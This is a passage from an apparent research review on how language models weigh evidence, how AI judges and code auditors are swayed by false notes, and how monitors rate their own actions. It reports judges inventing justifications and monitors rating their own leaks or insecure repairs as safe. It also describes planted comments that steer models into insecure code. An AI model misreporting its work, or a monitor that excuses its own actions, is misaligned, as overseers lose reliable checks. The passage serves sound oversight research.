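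The researchers tried to weaken the prior either by adding a line telling the model not to rely on its prior knowledge or by retraining a single layer on a few thousand examples.

| Task | Original accuracy | With the added line | With one layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 11.5% | 49.2% | 72.3% |
| Shifted words | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.4% |
| Acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 99.9% |

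The added line gives no information about any answer, so the gains in counting and acronyms suggest that the model could already do much better than it did. The line hardly helped with the shifted words.

Retraining helped with all three, but retraining can teach a new skill as well as bring out an existing one. To rule out memorising, Zhang and colleagues tested the model only on answers that never appeared in the retraining examples. They also retrained it on two tasks where no answer is especially common (multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters). The model improved less on these, which supports their view that retraining mainly removed the influence of the prior. However, multiplication may just be harder to learn from a few thousand examples.

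Researchers also looked for the prior inside the model. To find out what the model expected, they had it guess each answer before seeing the encoded word. They then converted the activations at each layer into a ranking of possible answers, as if that layer were the last. Most layers followed the prior on either all the questions or none of them, so the prior seems to act at particular stages.

Finding the prior didn't make it easy to remove. Two methods that adjust the activations along a single direction lowered accuracy on acronyms from 12.8% to 3.9% with one and 6.7% with the other. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read the right answer from the activations, but their accuracy fell to zero on answers that hadn't appeared in training. The researchers never read the right answer directly out of the model. They inferred that the necessary information was there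 because a short instruction or a small amount of retraining was enough to bring it out.

### An old fact and a newer one

Language models learn from text written over many years, so a model may have learned the names of both a company's former chief executive and its current one. If it gives the old name, it may never have learned the new one, or it may have learned both and favoured the old one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in four small open-weight models.

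They collected 8,746 changes of office between 2010 and 2024, including heads of government, chief executives and sports coaches. For each change, they asked the model who holds the post, then asked again with a date after the change, as in "As of 2024, who was...". They counted a case as a conflict if the model gave the old name a higher probability than the new one without the date, but a lower probability with it. The new name also had to be reasonably probable with the date, to show that the model had learned it.

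Each model favoured the old name in about 4,700 cases, but only 101 to 596 of these counted as conflicts. In most of the others, there was no good evidence that the model had the newer fact available. A model that knew neither name would favour the old one about half the time, which is close to the overall rate of 53–54%. Hidden knowledge therefore exists, but it explains only a minority of the outdated answers in this test.

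Within the conflicts, putting a short date before the plain question made the new name more probable in 61–81% of cases, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen cases in which a date made the difference. The more informative result is that telling the model to answer with the most up-to-date fact worked in only 15–42% of the same cases. A specific date seems to bring out the newer fact better than a general request does.

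The researchers then copied activations from the dated question into the undated one, one layer at a time. At the most effective layer, this switched the model's preference to the new name in 72–85% of conflicts. That layer was usually near the end of the network, where the model has almost finished computing its answer. Copying activations there partly copies the answer itself, so the experiment doesn't show where the preference for the old name begins.

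In another test, Hossain and colleagues calculated the average shift in activations that a date produces and added it to the activations for undated questions, rather than copying activations from the same question. This switched the preference in 29–62% of the conflicts, compared with 18–31% for a random change of the same size. In one model the difference was only 29% versus 24%. The direction of the change matters, but many of these preferences can't have been very strong if a random change can switch up to 31% of them.

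All these figures compare the probabilities of two specified names. When the models wrote freely, no method consistently produced the newer name. These models had been trained only to continue text, and they often replied with something other than a name. The study therefore doesn't show how often a chatbot fails to give a newer fact it could have given.

### Is the model looking at the right part of the picture?

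Researchers can measure which parts of an image a model attends to. As the model processes each token, it assigns attention weights to the other tokens available to it, including those that represent parts of the image. These weights determine how much information it takes from each one.

In CounterCount, models often gave the usual count for an animal or object with a part added or removed. Alzahrani and colleagues marked the parts to be counted in each altered picture and measured how much attention the model gave those areas when it chose its answer. In the two models they examined, the marked areas received 35% and 20% more attention when the model answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. This correlation doesn't establish that the extra attention caused the correct answers, because some pictures may make the parts easier both to find and to count.

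They then increased the attention directly. Models compute attention in many parallel units called heads, and the researchers chose the 5–10% of heads that best picked out the marked areas. They multiplied the weight on those areas by two or three and rescaled the total:

new share = boost × old share ÷ (boost × old share + rest)

If the marked area had 10% of a head's attention, tripling its weight would raise its share to 30 ÷ (30 + 90), or 25%. In some versions, the researchers also blocked the chosen heads from using the rest of the picture.

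Boosting attention to image regions that people had marked raised accuracy on altered pictures in all 14 open-weight models, by 3.3 percentage points on average, and reduced usual answers by 4.0 points. The researchers tried 12 settings for each model and kept the best, which tends to make the gain look larger than it is. They argue that boosting attention adds no information, so the models must already have had visual evidence that they weren't using. The boost adds nothing to the image itself, but the marks show where to look, which is useful information in a counting task.

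The 3.3-point gain from redirecting attention shows that the models had some evidence they weren't using. But that gain is less than a tenth of the gap between their scores on ordinary and altered pictures. Unless another way of redirecting attention would work much better, too little attention to the right parts of the picture explains only a small share of the errors.

### Signs that an answer doesn't depend on the image

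Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for internal signs that a model wasn't using a picture it had been given. They asked two vision-language models the same questions with and without the picture. A response with the picture counted as a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and as a non-mirage if the model, without the picture, said it couldn't answer. They also rephrased each question in four ways to find pairs of responses to the same picture that had different labels, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic.

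On radiology questions, a probe trained on the models' activations identified the label correctly 75% of the time for the smaller model and 72% for the larger one. A classifier that saw only the words of the response scored 62% and 59%, and guessing would score 50%. On two other sets of questions, the probe did worse, scoring 57–58% for the larger model. Another probe compared activations with and without the image and scored up to 97%, but that score is harder to interpret because the labels come from the same kind of comparison.

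The labels are also uncertain. If a model expects a normal chest X-ray and is shown one, it could examine the picture carefully and still give the same answer as before seeing it, which Ben-Levi and colleagues would call a mirage. The probes may therefore detect that the picture had little effect on the response, rather than that the model ignored it. They also don't show that the model had the correct answer internally.

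Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two ways to answer without using the picture. A model may work out the answer from the question's wording, or it may construct a false visual impression and describe that. To see how much the wording helps, they measured

help from the wording = log(probability of the right answer given the question) − log(probability of the right answer given only "What is the answer?")

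In the smaller model, this value was positive for two general and medical exams (1.20 and 0.30) but negative for the radiology questions (−0.41). A model that repeats its answer about an X-ray can't be relying on helpful wording, so some other expectation must be involved. We can only guess whether it forms anything like a false image, because the researchers didn't test the effect of changing the activations.

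### Do models update their beliefs rationally?

The experiments so far show that information can be available to a model without determining its answer. Researchers have also tested whether models give evidence the right weight, and some of these tests work even when no one knows the correct answer.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, start from a basic property of rational belief. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and is waiting for news. Good news would raise the estimate to 90%, and bad news would lower it to 40%. If 80% is the right estimate for now, good news has to be four times as likely as bad news. The average change is then zero:

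0.8 × 10 points − 0.2 × 40 points = 0

The forecaster will usually become more confident, but the rare falls in confidence are larger, so the average change is zero. If it were above zero, the forecaster should already have given a higher estimate. A rational starting belief therefore can't be used to predict the average change.

The Martingale Score measures how far a model departs from this. Researchers collect its beliefs on many questions before and after a step of reasoning, and fit a straight line:

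change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The score is M, the slope of the line. It should be about zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further. Here is an invented example with four questions:

| Starting belief | Later belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | −6 points |
| 40% | 38% | −2 points |
| 60% | 62% | +2 points |
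| 80% | 86% | +6 points |

Each extra 10 points of starting belief goes with 2 more points of change, so M is 0.2. The model becomes more confident in its starting belief.

A study by He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. Another model read the reasoning and scored how strongly it supported each conclusion. When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for the forum debates.

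These numbers describe a single step, so even small ones can add up over several. If M is 0.1 and a belief of 50% stays where it is, a belief of 70% moves to 72% after one step and about 82% after five. Asking models to think critically barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with the request and 0.075 without it.

Forecasting results were better when two copies of a model debated each other, with none of the 18 scores reliably different from zero. In paper decisions, however, all 18 debate scores were positive, 11 of them reliably so.

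A model could get a positive score without any error in its final answer if it writes its first thoughts too cautiously and then appears more confident when it states its real view. But on forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions, so becoming surer doesn't seem to have brought the models closer to the truth. He and colleagues didn't find that link for paper decisions, where the "correct" answer is a disputable judgement.

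Random mistakes in scoring the starting beliefs probably don't explain the results either. If the scoring model accidentally rates a starting belief too high, the next rating will tend to be lower, which pushes M below zero rather than above it.

One possible cause is that a model reads its earlier reasoning as input and counts an early leaning twice, as the brain may do when it glimpses something unclearly. He et al. measured the growth in confidence but didn't test this explanation.

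### How far do models move when they get new evidence?

The Martingale Score experiments mainly tested how models reason about information they already have. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, instead gave models new evidence and compared two changes in odds. The expected change comes from the model's own likelihood ratio for two hypotheses, and the observed change from how its odds between them actually move:

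expected change = log(likelihood ratio)

observed change = log(odds after the evidence) − log(odds before it)

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, across many cases, between how much a model changes its probabilities after seeing evidence and the change Bayes' theorem implies from the model's own probabilities. It measures whether those probabilities fit together, so a model with false beliefs can still score well. For example, a model that wrongly thinks clouds make rain less likely can score well by consistently lowering its estimate of rain when it sees clouds.

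Every model tested had a positive coefficient, and larger models generally scored higher. In the Llama family, the coefficient rose from 0.66 for a model with about one billion parameters (learned weights) to 0.74 for one with eight billion. This shows that the models do take evidence into account, and that larger ones generally do so more consistently.

But a model can have a high correlation and still update too little. If its log odds always changed by exactly half as much as they should, the correlation would still be 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also measured the slope of the observed change against the expected change. A model that updated correctly would have a slope of 1, but the models they list had slopes between 0.30 and 0.48.

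At a slope of 0.48, evidence that should shift the odds by 100 to 1 shifts them by only about 9 to 1. Suppose a model starts at 20 to 1 for its usual answer. The evidence should bring it to 5 to 1 for the other answer, but the model ends up at about 2 to 1 for the usual one. It has registered the evidence and moved in the right direction, but not far enough to change its answer.

This is the clearest numerical example of how a model could use evidence and still answer from expectation, but part of the low slope may come from how it was measured. Imran and colleagues took probabilities from the wording of each hypothesis and piece of evidence, and the slope was lower when the evidence was less probable as text. Errors in the estimated likelihood ratios would also lower the slope. The models had at most about 14 billion parameters and weren't trained as chatbots, so the figure may not apply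 to current assistants.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with evidence of different kinds. They asked each model for an answer and its confidence, first without any evidence and then with it. GPT-4o gave these results on 200 science questions:

| Evidence | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
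| Correct | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct, with some false statements added | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| False | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| About something else | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Right answer, supported by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% |

Much of this is sensible. GPT-4o became more confident with correct evidence and less confident with false evidence, and adding some false statements to good evidence did little harm. Both models also reported more confidence when evidence came from a reputable source, was more recent or detailed, or was based on an experiment. This agrees with Shapira and colleagues' finding that models are sensitive to a source's credibility.

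Irrelevant text lowered GPT-4o's confidence by 6 points, though it should have had no effect. GPT-3.5 made a more serious error on maths problems, where false working raised its confidence from 74% to 93% while lowering its accuracy from 8% to 2%.

Kim and colleagues seem too strict in treating the use of guesses and vague memories as a failure to recognise unreliable evidence. A guess from someone who is often right is still some evidence, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 15 points while its confidence fell slightly. Their measure also averages confidence in whatever answer the model gives, but a model that switches answers after reading contrary evidence may reasonably be as confident in its new answer as it was in the old one.

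So models update on evidence, often in the right direction, but they can update by the wrong amount, and unrelated text can affect how much they update. The three studies measure different things in models that are now old or small. None gives a general rate at which current models underweight evidence.

### Is a language model like a predicting brain?

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain perceives by correcting its own predictions. It may seem to explain why a model can register the evidence and still answer from expectation, because language models also learn by reducing prediction errors.

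In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov compared language models with active inference, a form of predictive processing in which a creature reduces its prediction errors both by changing its beliefs and by acting on the world. They argued that language models fit this description in most respects, since the models learn to predict their input and their output affects the world. They thought the main thing missing was a tight loop in which a model acts and then perceives the results, and they expected this loop to tighten as people gave models more ways to act.

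The comparison helps explain where a model's expectations come from, since reducing prediction error on ordinary text teaches a model what is common. It is less useful for explaining what happens when the model answers a question.

In predictive processing, errors keep correcting the brain's interpretation while a person is looking. A deployed language model has usually finished training, so prediction errors no longer change its weights. It can still use new information in its prompt, which can resemble Bayesian updating. But when it writes an answer, it chooses each token and then reads that token as input. If it writes "four" when the answer is "five", it gets no new evidence from the world to correct the mistake.

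The difference is even clearer with pictures. If someone expects four legs and sees five, a brain that works by prediction should register the extra leg as an error. Vision-language models usually learn to predict text about a picture rather than the picture itself, so the fifth leg is just part of the input, which the model may or may not use. The debate about whether human priors are too strong or too weak therefore doesn't simply carry over to these models. Increasing a model's attention to the leg isn't the same as increasing the precision of a sensory error, even if both make the evidence count for more.

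Since 2023, developers have given models many more ways to act and see the results. A model that runs a program gets an error message if the program fails, and one that searches the web can find out that its information is old. This brings models closer to the loop that Kulveit and colleagues described, but they still have to interpret the feedback as they do any other input. Gemini 3 accepted the date after searching the web, while Mythos 5 explained away most signs that it was on the real internet.

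## Does a stated verdict change what an AI judge finds?

An AI judge with tools can get the same kind of feedback that persuaded Gemini 3 about the date. It can query a finished database or run a repaired program, so a false claim about the work should mislead it less than it would mislead a judge that only reads. Brown and colleagues tested this with the false note they attributed to an expert.

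### One false sentence

Each judge got a complete record of another AI system's attempt at a task, along with tools for inspecting the result. The tasks were database changes, file sorting, web research, work in a computer terminal, and repairs to real software. Separate automatic checks showed which attempts had succeeded.

The judges first assessed every attempt three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judges then assessed every attempt three more times with a note saying that the expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

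| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 75.1% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note, but with it, Opus gave up more correct verdicts than any other judge, nearly 40% of its total. Results also varied by task. Qwen3 gave up 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on database changes, while Sonnet 4.6 gave up only 10 of 393 on software repairs. Sonnet had produced those repairs itself, which may have made it more inclined to stand by them.

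All four judges were more likely to change a wrong verdict than a correct one, so they didn't simply defer to the note. But they started with far more correct verdicts than wrong ones, and three of the four became less accurate overall. A real reviewer would probably reduce accuracy less, because this note always contradicted the judge. It was therefore wrong whenever the judge was right, which is three-quarters of the time for a judge with 75% accuracy.

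### Confirming the work and failing it

In the database migration, an AI agent had to add 200 customers to a company's records. Without a note, the judge counted the new rows, checked their ID numbers and required fields, and compared a few email addresses with the original list. Everything matched, and the judge passed the work with 99% confidence.

According to the note in another run, an expert had verified that the agent definitely hadn't succeeded. The judge ran the same checks and got the same results. It counted again to reconcile them with the expert's claim, and still found all 200 rows. It concluded that the evidence strongly indicated success, but added, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." It failed the work with 70% confidence and listed the expert's statement as evidence alongside its own database queries.

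A model's stated confidence is only a rough guide to its beliefs, but taken literally, the judge went from odds of 99 to 1 that the work was sound to odds of 7 to 3 that it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, that shift would be justified only if the expert were about 230 times as likely to condemn unsound work as to condemn sound work. Even an expert who caught every failure would have to condemn sound work less than once in 230 cases. Few reviewers are that reliable, and the judge knew nothing about this one except a job description.

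### Which notes carry the most weight

To find out what made the note persuasive, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 attempts that had failed, with a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and asked which errors each attempt contained. They then added a note claiming that the attempt contained all of them. Their measure was the share of the remaining errors that the judge now marked as present:

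effect of the note = (errors marked with it − errors marked without it) ÷ (errors on the list − errors marked without it)

A note that asserted the errors were there had an effect of 46–65%, depending on its grammar. A note that asked the judge to check for the same errors had an effect of only 22–24%. The stated source and the degree of certainty also mattered:

| What varied | Wording | Effect |
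|---|---|---|
| Source | A domain expert | 80% |
| | A reviewer | 69% |
| | No source given | 62% |
| | An automated checker | 54% |
| | An earlier AI judge | 38% |
| Certainty (from an automated checker) | "definitely" | 62% |
| | "likely" | 41% |
| | "appearing to" | 35% |
| | "possibly" | 22% |

The order makes sense, since an expert who is certain deserves more weight than a program that is guessing. The size of the effect is harder to justify, because attempts that fail in every listed way at once must be rare. But the researchers had no answer key for these errors, so some of the extra errors may have been real.

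The note's position mattered too. The note's effect was 77% when it appeared in the judge's standing instructions, 66% in a message at the end, and 43% as a step in the record of the work. Repeating it 25 times throughout the record had no more effect than including it once.

Even a casual remark changed some pass-or-fail verdicts. In one test, the note began "I only skimmed this quickly" and suggested that the agent might not have finished. On average across all combinations of judge and task, this note overturned 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Some of these flips may be ordinary variation between runs. In one published example, the judge's verdicts were split two to one across runs before it saw any note.

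### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues had three AI models compare each judge's work with and without the note and sort the harmful flips into three kinds. In the most common kind, the judge reached the right conclusion but then deferred to the note, as in the database example. This kind accounted for 67–75% of the Claude judges' harmful flips, while the smaller open-weight judges' flips were spread more evenly across the three kinds.

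The judge didn't always defer so openly. In one web research task, an agent had listed a Chinese fiddle in a museum as a "huqin", while the museum called it an "erhu". With and without the note, the judge found the same article explaining that the erhu belongs to the huqin family. Without the note, it decided the name was close enough and passed the work, but with the note it called the name factually incorrect and failed the work. Either reading is defensible, so a person checking only the explanation written with the note would see an ordinary strict judgement.

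Other judges invented support for the note. In one file-sorting task, the judge confirmed that all nine files were in the right folders, then argued that the agent had worked in a backup copy and that the real check would be run elsewhere. The judge had already run a command whose output showed that this folder was the one under evaluation.

A judge could also stop checking too early. In one case, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 instead. Without being told a verdict, the judge compared the table with the real data and scored the work 25 out of 100. When told that an expert had found the work complete, the judge never looked at the real data. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own sample, but called this a minor concern and scored the work 95.

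Three people also classified 97 of the harmful flips, attributing 73% to deference, 18% to stopping early and 9% to invention. This supports the finding that deference was the main problem, but the AI classifiers had labelled 26 of the 97 as invention, nearly three times as many as the people did. Brown and colleagues also report that judges invented most when the task had a clear right answer, where it's harder to explain the evidence away. That pattern is based on the AI classifications, so it may be unreliable.

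*The Silent Judge* (2025) tested judges that had no tools by attaching labels to the answers they compared, such as whether a human or an AI had written them. The labels changed verdicts, but the judges' justifications never mentioned them. Unlike a judge that writes "I defer to the expert", these judges gave readers no reason to suspect that the labels had mattered.

### Why more investigation didn't protect the Claude judges

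Harmful flips became somewhat rarer as the two open-weight judges took more steps, but more common as the two Claude judges did. These correlations were weak, between 0.1 and 0.3 in size, but they provide no evidence that checking more thoroughly protected the Claude judges.

This is probably because the Claude judges usually already had the decisive evidence. In the database example, the second count confirmed the first, but the judge then disregarded both. More checking does little for a judge that discounts whatever it finds, though it can help one that would otherwise stop too early.

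The extra steps may also result from the conflict rather than cause the flip. A judge whose findings contradict an expert has a reason to check again, and difficult cases probably take more steps and leave more room for doubt. Nobody assigned the judges a number of steps, so we can't tell from the data whether making a Claude judge investigate more would help or hurt.

Notes sometimes improved the judge's investigation. In another web research task, the judge couldn't open a page listing a film director's favourite films, so it assumed that the agent had described the list correctly. When given a note that the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy of the page and saw that one of the films the agent had named wasn't on it. About a third of the helpful flips came from better checking like this. In most of the rest, the judge deferred to a note that happened to be right, or reinterpreted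 what it already knew.

### False assurances in code audits

Brown and colleagues' note gave a verdict on the whole job, but in practice an AI judge may instead get many small claims from another program. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied this with static analysis, in which a program looks for problems in code without running it. They collected 916 pairs of functions from real software, each pair with one version that had a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. Eleven setups of models from four Chinese companies then judged whether the functions were vulnerable, in 16,572 audits.

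The researchers wrote their own analyser so that they would know which notes were true. To make a false assurance, they took a function with a missing safety check and added a note claiming that the check was there. In one case, they wrote that line 12 made sure a number wasn't negative, when it only returned −1. To make a false alarm, they took a repaired function and claimed that its check was missing. The model could disprove nearly all of these claims by reading the code.

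True notes barely helped the two DeepSeek setups tested. Showing them everything the analyser had correctly found raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Notes limited to the operations that mattered for the repair raised it by 4–6 points, which could also be chance.

False assurances did more harm. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but only 64% when given false assurances about them. Liu and Gao later tested seven models, and detection fell by 13–19 points in four of them. The true notes had warned that a check was missing, so part of each drop may come from losing that warning rather than from believing the assurance.

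False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it. The chat model correctly cleared 67% of repaired functions when given true notes and 79% when given false alarms. The false alarms seem to have prompted the model to look for the check, and finding it apparently convinced the model more than reading a note that listed it.

Some models call most functions vulnerable, so a false alarm can't push them much further. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts in the direction of its own claim:

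effect of assurances = share judged safe with false assurances − share judged safe with true notes

effect of alarms = share judged vulnerable with false alarms − share judged vulnerable with true notes

On average across the seven later models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points toward "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". False assurances moved verdicts further toward the stated verdict than false alarms did in six of the seven models, and the average difference was about 16 points.

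The written answers suggest why. DeepSeek's chat model disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers but a false assurance in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked the same model to check every claim separately, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. The model could evidently disprove most false assurances but often didn't try, because it has less reason to search when told that something is present than when told it is missing.

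The separate check also showed that the model was too sceptical of warnings. It rejected 45% of true warnings but only 2% of true assurances. Its frequent objections to false alarms therefore didn't all come from careful checking, and in a real audit the same scepticism could lead it to dismiss a genuine flaw.

### Willingness to flag and ability to tell

A note can change a judge's willingness to object (its criterion) or its ability to tell good work from bad (its sensitivity). *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that irrelevant context mainly affects willingness to object.

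They gave eight models functions from the same public collection that Liu and Gao used. In one test, they told the models that an automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable. When told "vulnerable" instead of "safe", Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 28 percentage points more of the flawed functions but also wrongly flagged 32 points more of the sound ones. For Llama 3.3, the figures were 41 and 45. GPT-5.2 and Mistral instead flagged fewer functions when told the code was vulnerable.

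The researchers also varied the stated author and the wording of the task. Across all 48 comparisons, each extra point of detection came with about one extra point of false alarms, so the models became more likely to flag code without getting better at finding flaws.

However, these models had little ability to detect flaws in the first place. Half of the functions in the test were flawed, and between 49% and 55% of the functions the models flagged were flawed, so flagging at random would have done about as well. If a reviewer can learn almost nothing from the code, it's reasonable to rely on an earlier analysis, and doing so would increase both correct and false alarms.

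Shahriar and colleagues reply that a model using the earlier verdict sensibly would inspect the code more closely, which shouldn't turn up flaws in sound code. They also found that models often invented a flaw to justify a changed verdict. In one set of nine functions that GPT-5.2 flagged only after a cue about the author, it identified the real flaw in only two. Even if it is reasonable to rely on the earlier analysis, that doesn't justify presenting an invented flaw as a finding.

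Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, provide a better test because their judges could do the task. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against a list of requirements, using customer reviews as evidence. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully the recommending system had checked its work. The most elaborate version included a claim that the system had verified the requirement that a bad recommendation violated.

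The judges caught at least 99% of bad recommendations however elaborate the account was. But they wrongly rejected 39% of good recommendations when given no account and 60% when given the most elaborate one. Their ability to tell good from bad stayed about the same, so the account mainly made them more willing to reject. Nearly all of the change came from three open-weight models.

Many of the wrongful rejections happened because the judge couldn't match reviews to restaurants. Labelling the reviews fixed this, but the three open-weight models still rejected more good recommendations when the account was more elaborate. A longer list of claimed checks seems to have made them require proof of each one. The bad recommendations were easy to catch, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same account could hide a subtler error.

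*Represented but misread* (2026) also supports the distinction. In 14 comparisons where models had room to become more or less willing to give an answer, attempts to change their willingness succeeded in all 14, but the models' ability to tell the cases apart changed reliably in only three.

Willingness to flag code doesn't fully explain the code audit results, though. Liu and Gao point out that if a note changed only a model's general willingness, alarms and assurances should have had similar effects in opposite directions. Instead, verdicts moved toward what the assurances claimed and away from what the alarms claimed.

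*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study in which telling two AI judges that all tests had passed didn't significantly change their verdicts. Farrag also tested six current models on short programs without any such claim. When asked only for a verdict, they wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs and accepted 1.0% of faulty ones. Reviewers this accurate have plenty of room to get worse, so they would be good subjects for testing whether a false verdict makes them worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones or only changes how willing they are to reject a program.

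### Are judges easier to alarm or to reassure?

Liu and Gao's auditors were easier to reassure than to alarm. Brown and colleagues mostly found the opposite.

| Task | Correct passes that became fails | Correct fails that became passes |
|---|---|---|
| Database changes | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| File sorting | 50% | 18% |
| Terminal work | 28% | 5% |
| Software repairs | 21% | 36% |

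The difference may come from how hard each claim is to disprove. Brown and colleagues' failure note said that some requirements were unmet, without naming any. To disprove it, a judge has to check every requirement and be confident that it has understood them all. Their success note said that every requirement was met, so a judge can disprove it by finding one that wasn't.

In the code audits, alarms were easier to disprove than assurances. The model could disprove an alarm about a particular missing check by finding that check, but to reject an assurance it had to establish that the check wasn't there. In both studies, the claim that was harder to disprove usually did more damage.

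Software repairs, the exception in Brown and colleagues' results, fit this explanation too. Those attempts often included tests that the repaired program had passed, so the judges could quickly answer a vague claim of failure. But Brown and colleagues note that the judges may also have seen these widely used tasks in training.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's chat model disproved false assurances almost as often as false alarms when asked to check them. The kind of claim also seems to affect whether a model checks at all. When Shahriar and colleagues gave models only a one-word verdict on the code, "safe" had the larger effect on some models and "vulnerable" on others, so auditing code doesn't by itself make models easier to reassure than to alarm.

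A judge's usual leaning may also matter. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges checking feedback on students' programs accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Such a judge probably approves a lot of work without being sure of it, and those verdicts should be easy to overturn. Several of Liu and Gao's models leaned the other way and flagged most functions, so assurances could change more of their verdicts than alarms could. But DeepSeek's chat model flagged only 36% of functions when it had no notes. False alarms could therefore change many of its verdicts, and they still made it more accurate.

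The source of the claim may also change its effect. Brown and colleagues attributed their note to an outside expert, and Liu and Gao's prompt described the analyser as exact for the code in question. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the reassurance came from the system under review, and it made some judges more suspicious, which is a reasonable response to a system that vouches for its own work.

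The two studies also differ in ways that make their figures hard to compare. Brown and colleagues compared a false note with no note, counting only verdicts that had been correct without it, while Liu and Gao compared false notes with true ones. Brown and colleagues' judges could use tools, whereas most of Liu and Gao's models read a single function with reasoning switched off. No model appeared in both studies. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would need to give the same judges both vague and specific claims, in both directions, about the same work.

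## Does a monitor judge work differently depending on who it thinks wrote it?

Developers often ask a model to check its own work because a follow-up question in the same conversation is easy to set up. For example, a coding assistant reviews a change it has just written, or an email assistant rates the risk of a message it has just sent. The model may judge work more leniently when it appears to be its own, even though nobody has told it that the work is sound.

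### The same action in a different place

Khullar and colleagues tested this in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all from 2025 or earlier. The models rated actions from 0 to 10. The researchers compared ratings of an action in a fresh conversation with ratings of the same action in the model's previous turn. They also had models produce an action and rate it in a single response.

The researchers used four main sets of tasks. In the first, models wrote repairs to real software, and automatic tests showed which repairs worked. In the second, the researchers planted comments in the code, supposedly from its maintainers, that steered models toward insecure repairs, and kept only the cases where the model complied. The third and fourth involved assistants using a computer. The third had 200 ready-made situations, half of them phishing or scam emails. In the fourth, an assistant with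 access to company email could leak confidential documents.

The researchers knew which software repairs worked, so they could measure how well the ratings separated those repairs from the rest. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen working repair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5.

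Suppose three working repairs are rated 9, 8 and 7, and three failing ones 6, 4 and 2. In all nine pairs of a working and a failing repair, the working one is rated higher, so the area is 1. If the model adds a point to every rating, the order stays the same and the area is still 1. But if it raises only the best-rated failing repair, from 6 to 8, one pair is tied, which counts as half, and another is in the wrong order, so the area falls to 7.5 ÷ 9, or 0.83.

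In the experiment, the area was 0.99 when the model saw its repairs in a fresh conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the repair was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the repair in one response. Khullar and colleagues found that ratings rose more for failing repairs than for working ones, so the models became worse at telling good work from bad. The labels in Shahriar and colleagues' code audits, by contrast, had mainly changed how willing models were to flag anything. In a fresh conversation, the models could recognise nearly all of the failures, so missing knowledge can't explain the drop.

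In one test with the insecure repairs, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a repair when it appeared as the monitor's own work. All the repairs were unsafe, so every approval was a mistake. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak 9 or 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction, with the higher rating for its own action, were five to ten times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer about insecure code didn't consistently help.

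The bias didn't appear in every model on every task. The tasks were also short, so they don't show how large the bias would be after an agent has worked for hours.

### Why "you wrote this" had little effect

The researchers also presented insecure code in a fresh conversation and varied only the stated author. They told the model that it had written the code, told it that another model had, or named no author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by at most half a point across these conditions. Ratings changed much more when the code was in the model's own turn.

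Position alone usually wasn't enough either. When the monitor's previous turn contained another model's code, the bias was usually much weaker or absent. Seven of the ten models judged essays they hadn't written as more harmful when the essays appeared to be their own. Position did change some ratings in the ready-made computer situations, even though the model hadn't chosen the actions.

Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognise their own output, and that having produced it works like a commitment. Training may contribute, because a model learns to continue a conversation coherently, and calling its own repair dangerous right after offering it would be an abrupt change of position. By contrast, a statement about who wrote the code is only another claim in the prompt, and doesn't imply that the code is safe. The experiments don't test this explanation. In Park and colleagues'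 disc experiment, people's own choices similarly biased them more than a cue did.

### Why stored examples make a monitor look better

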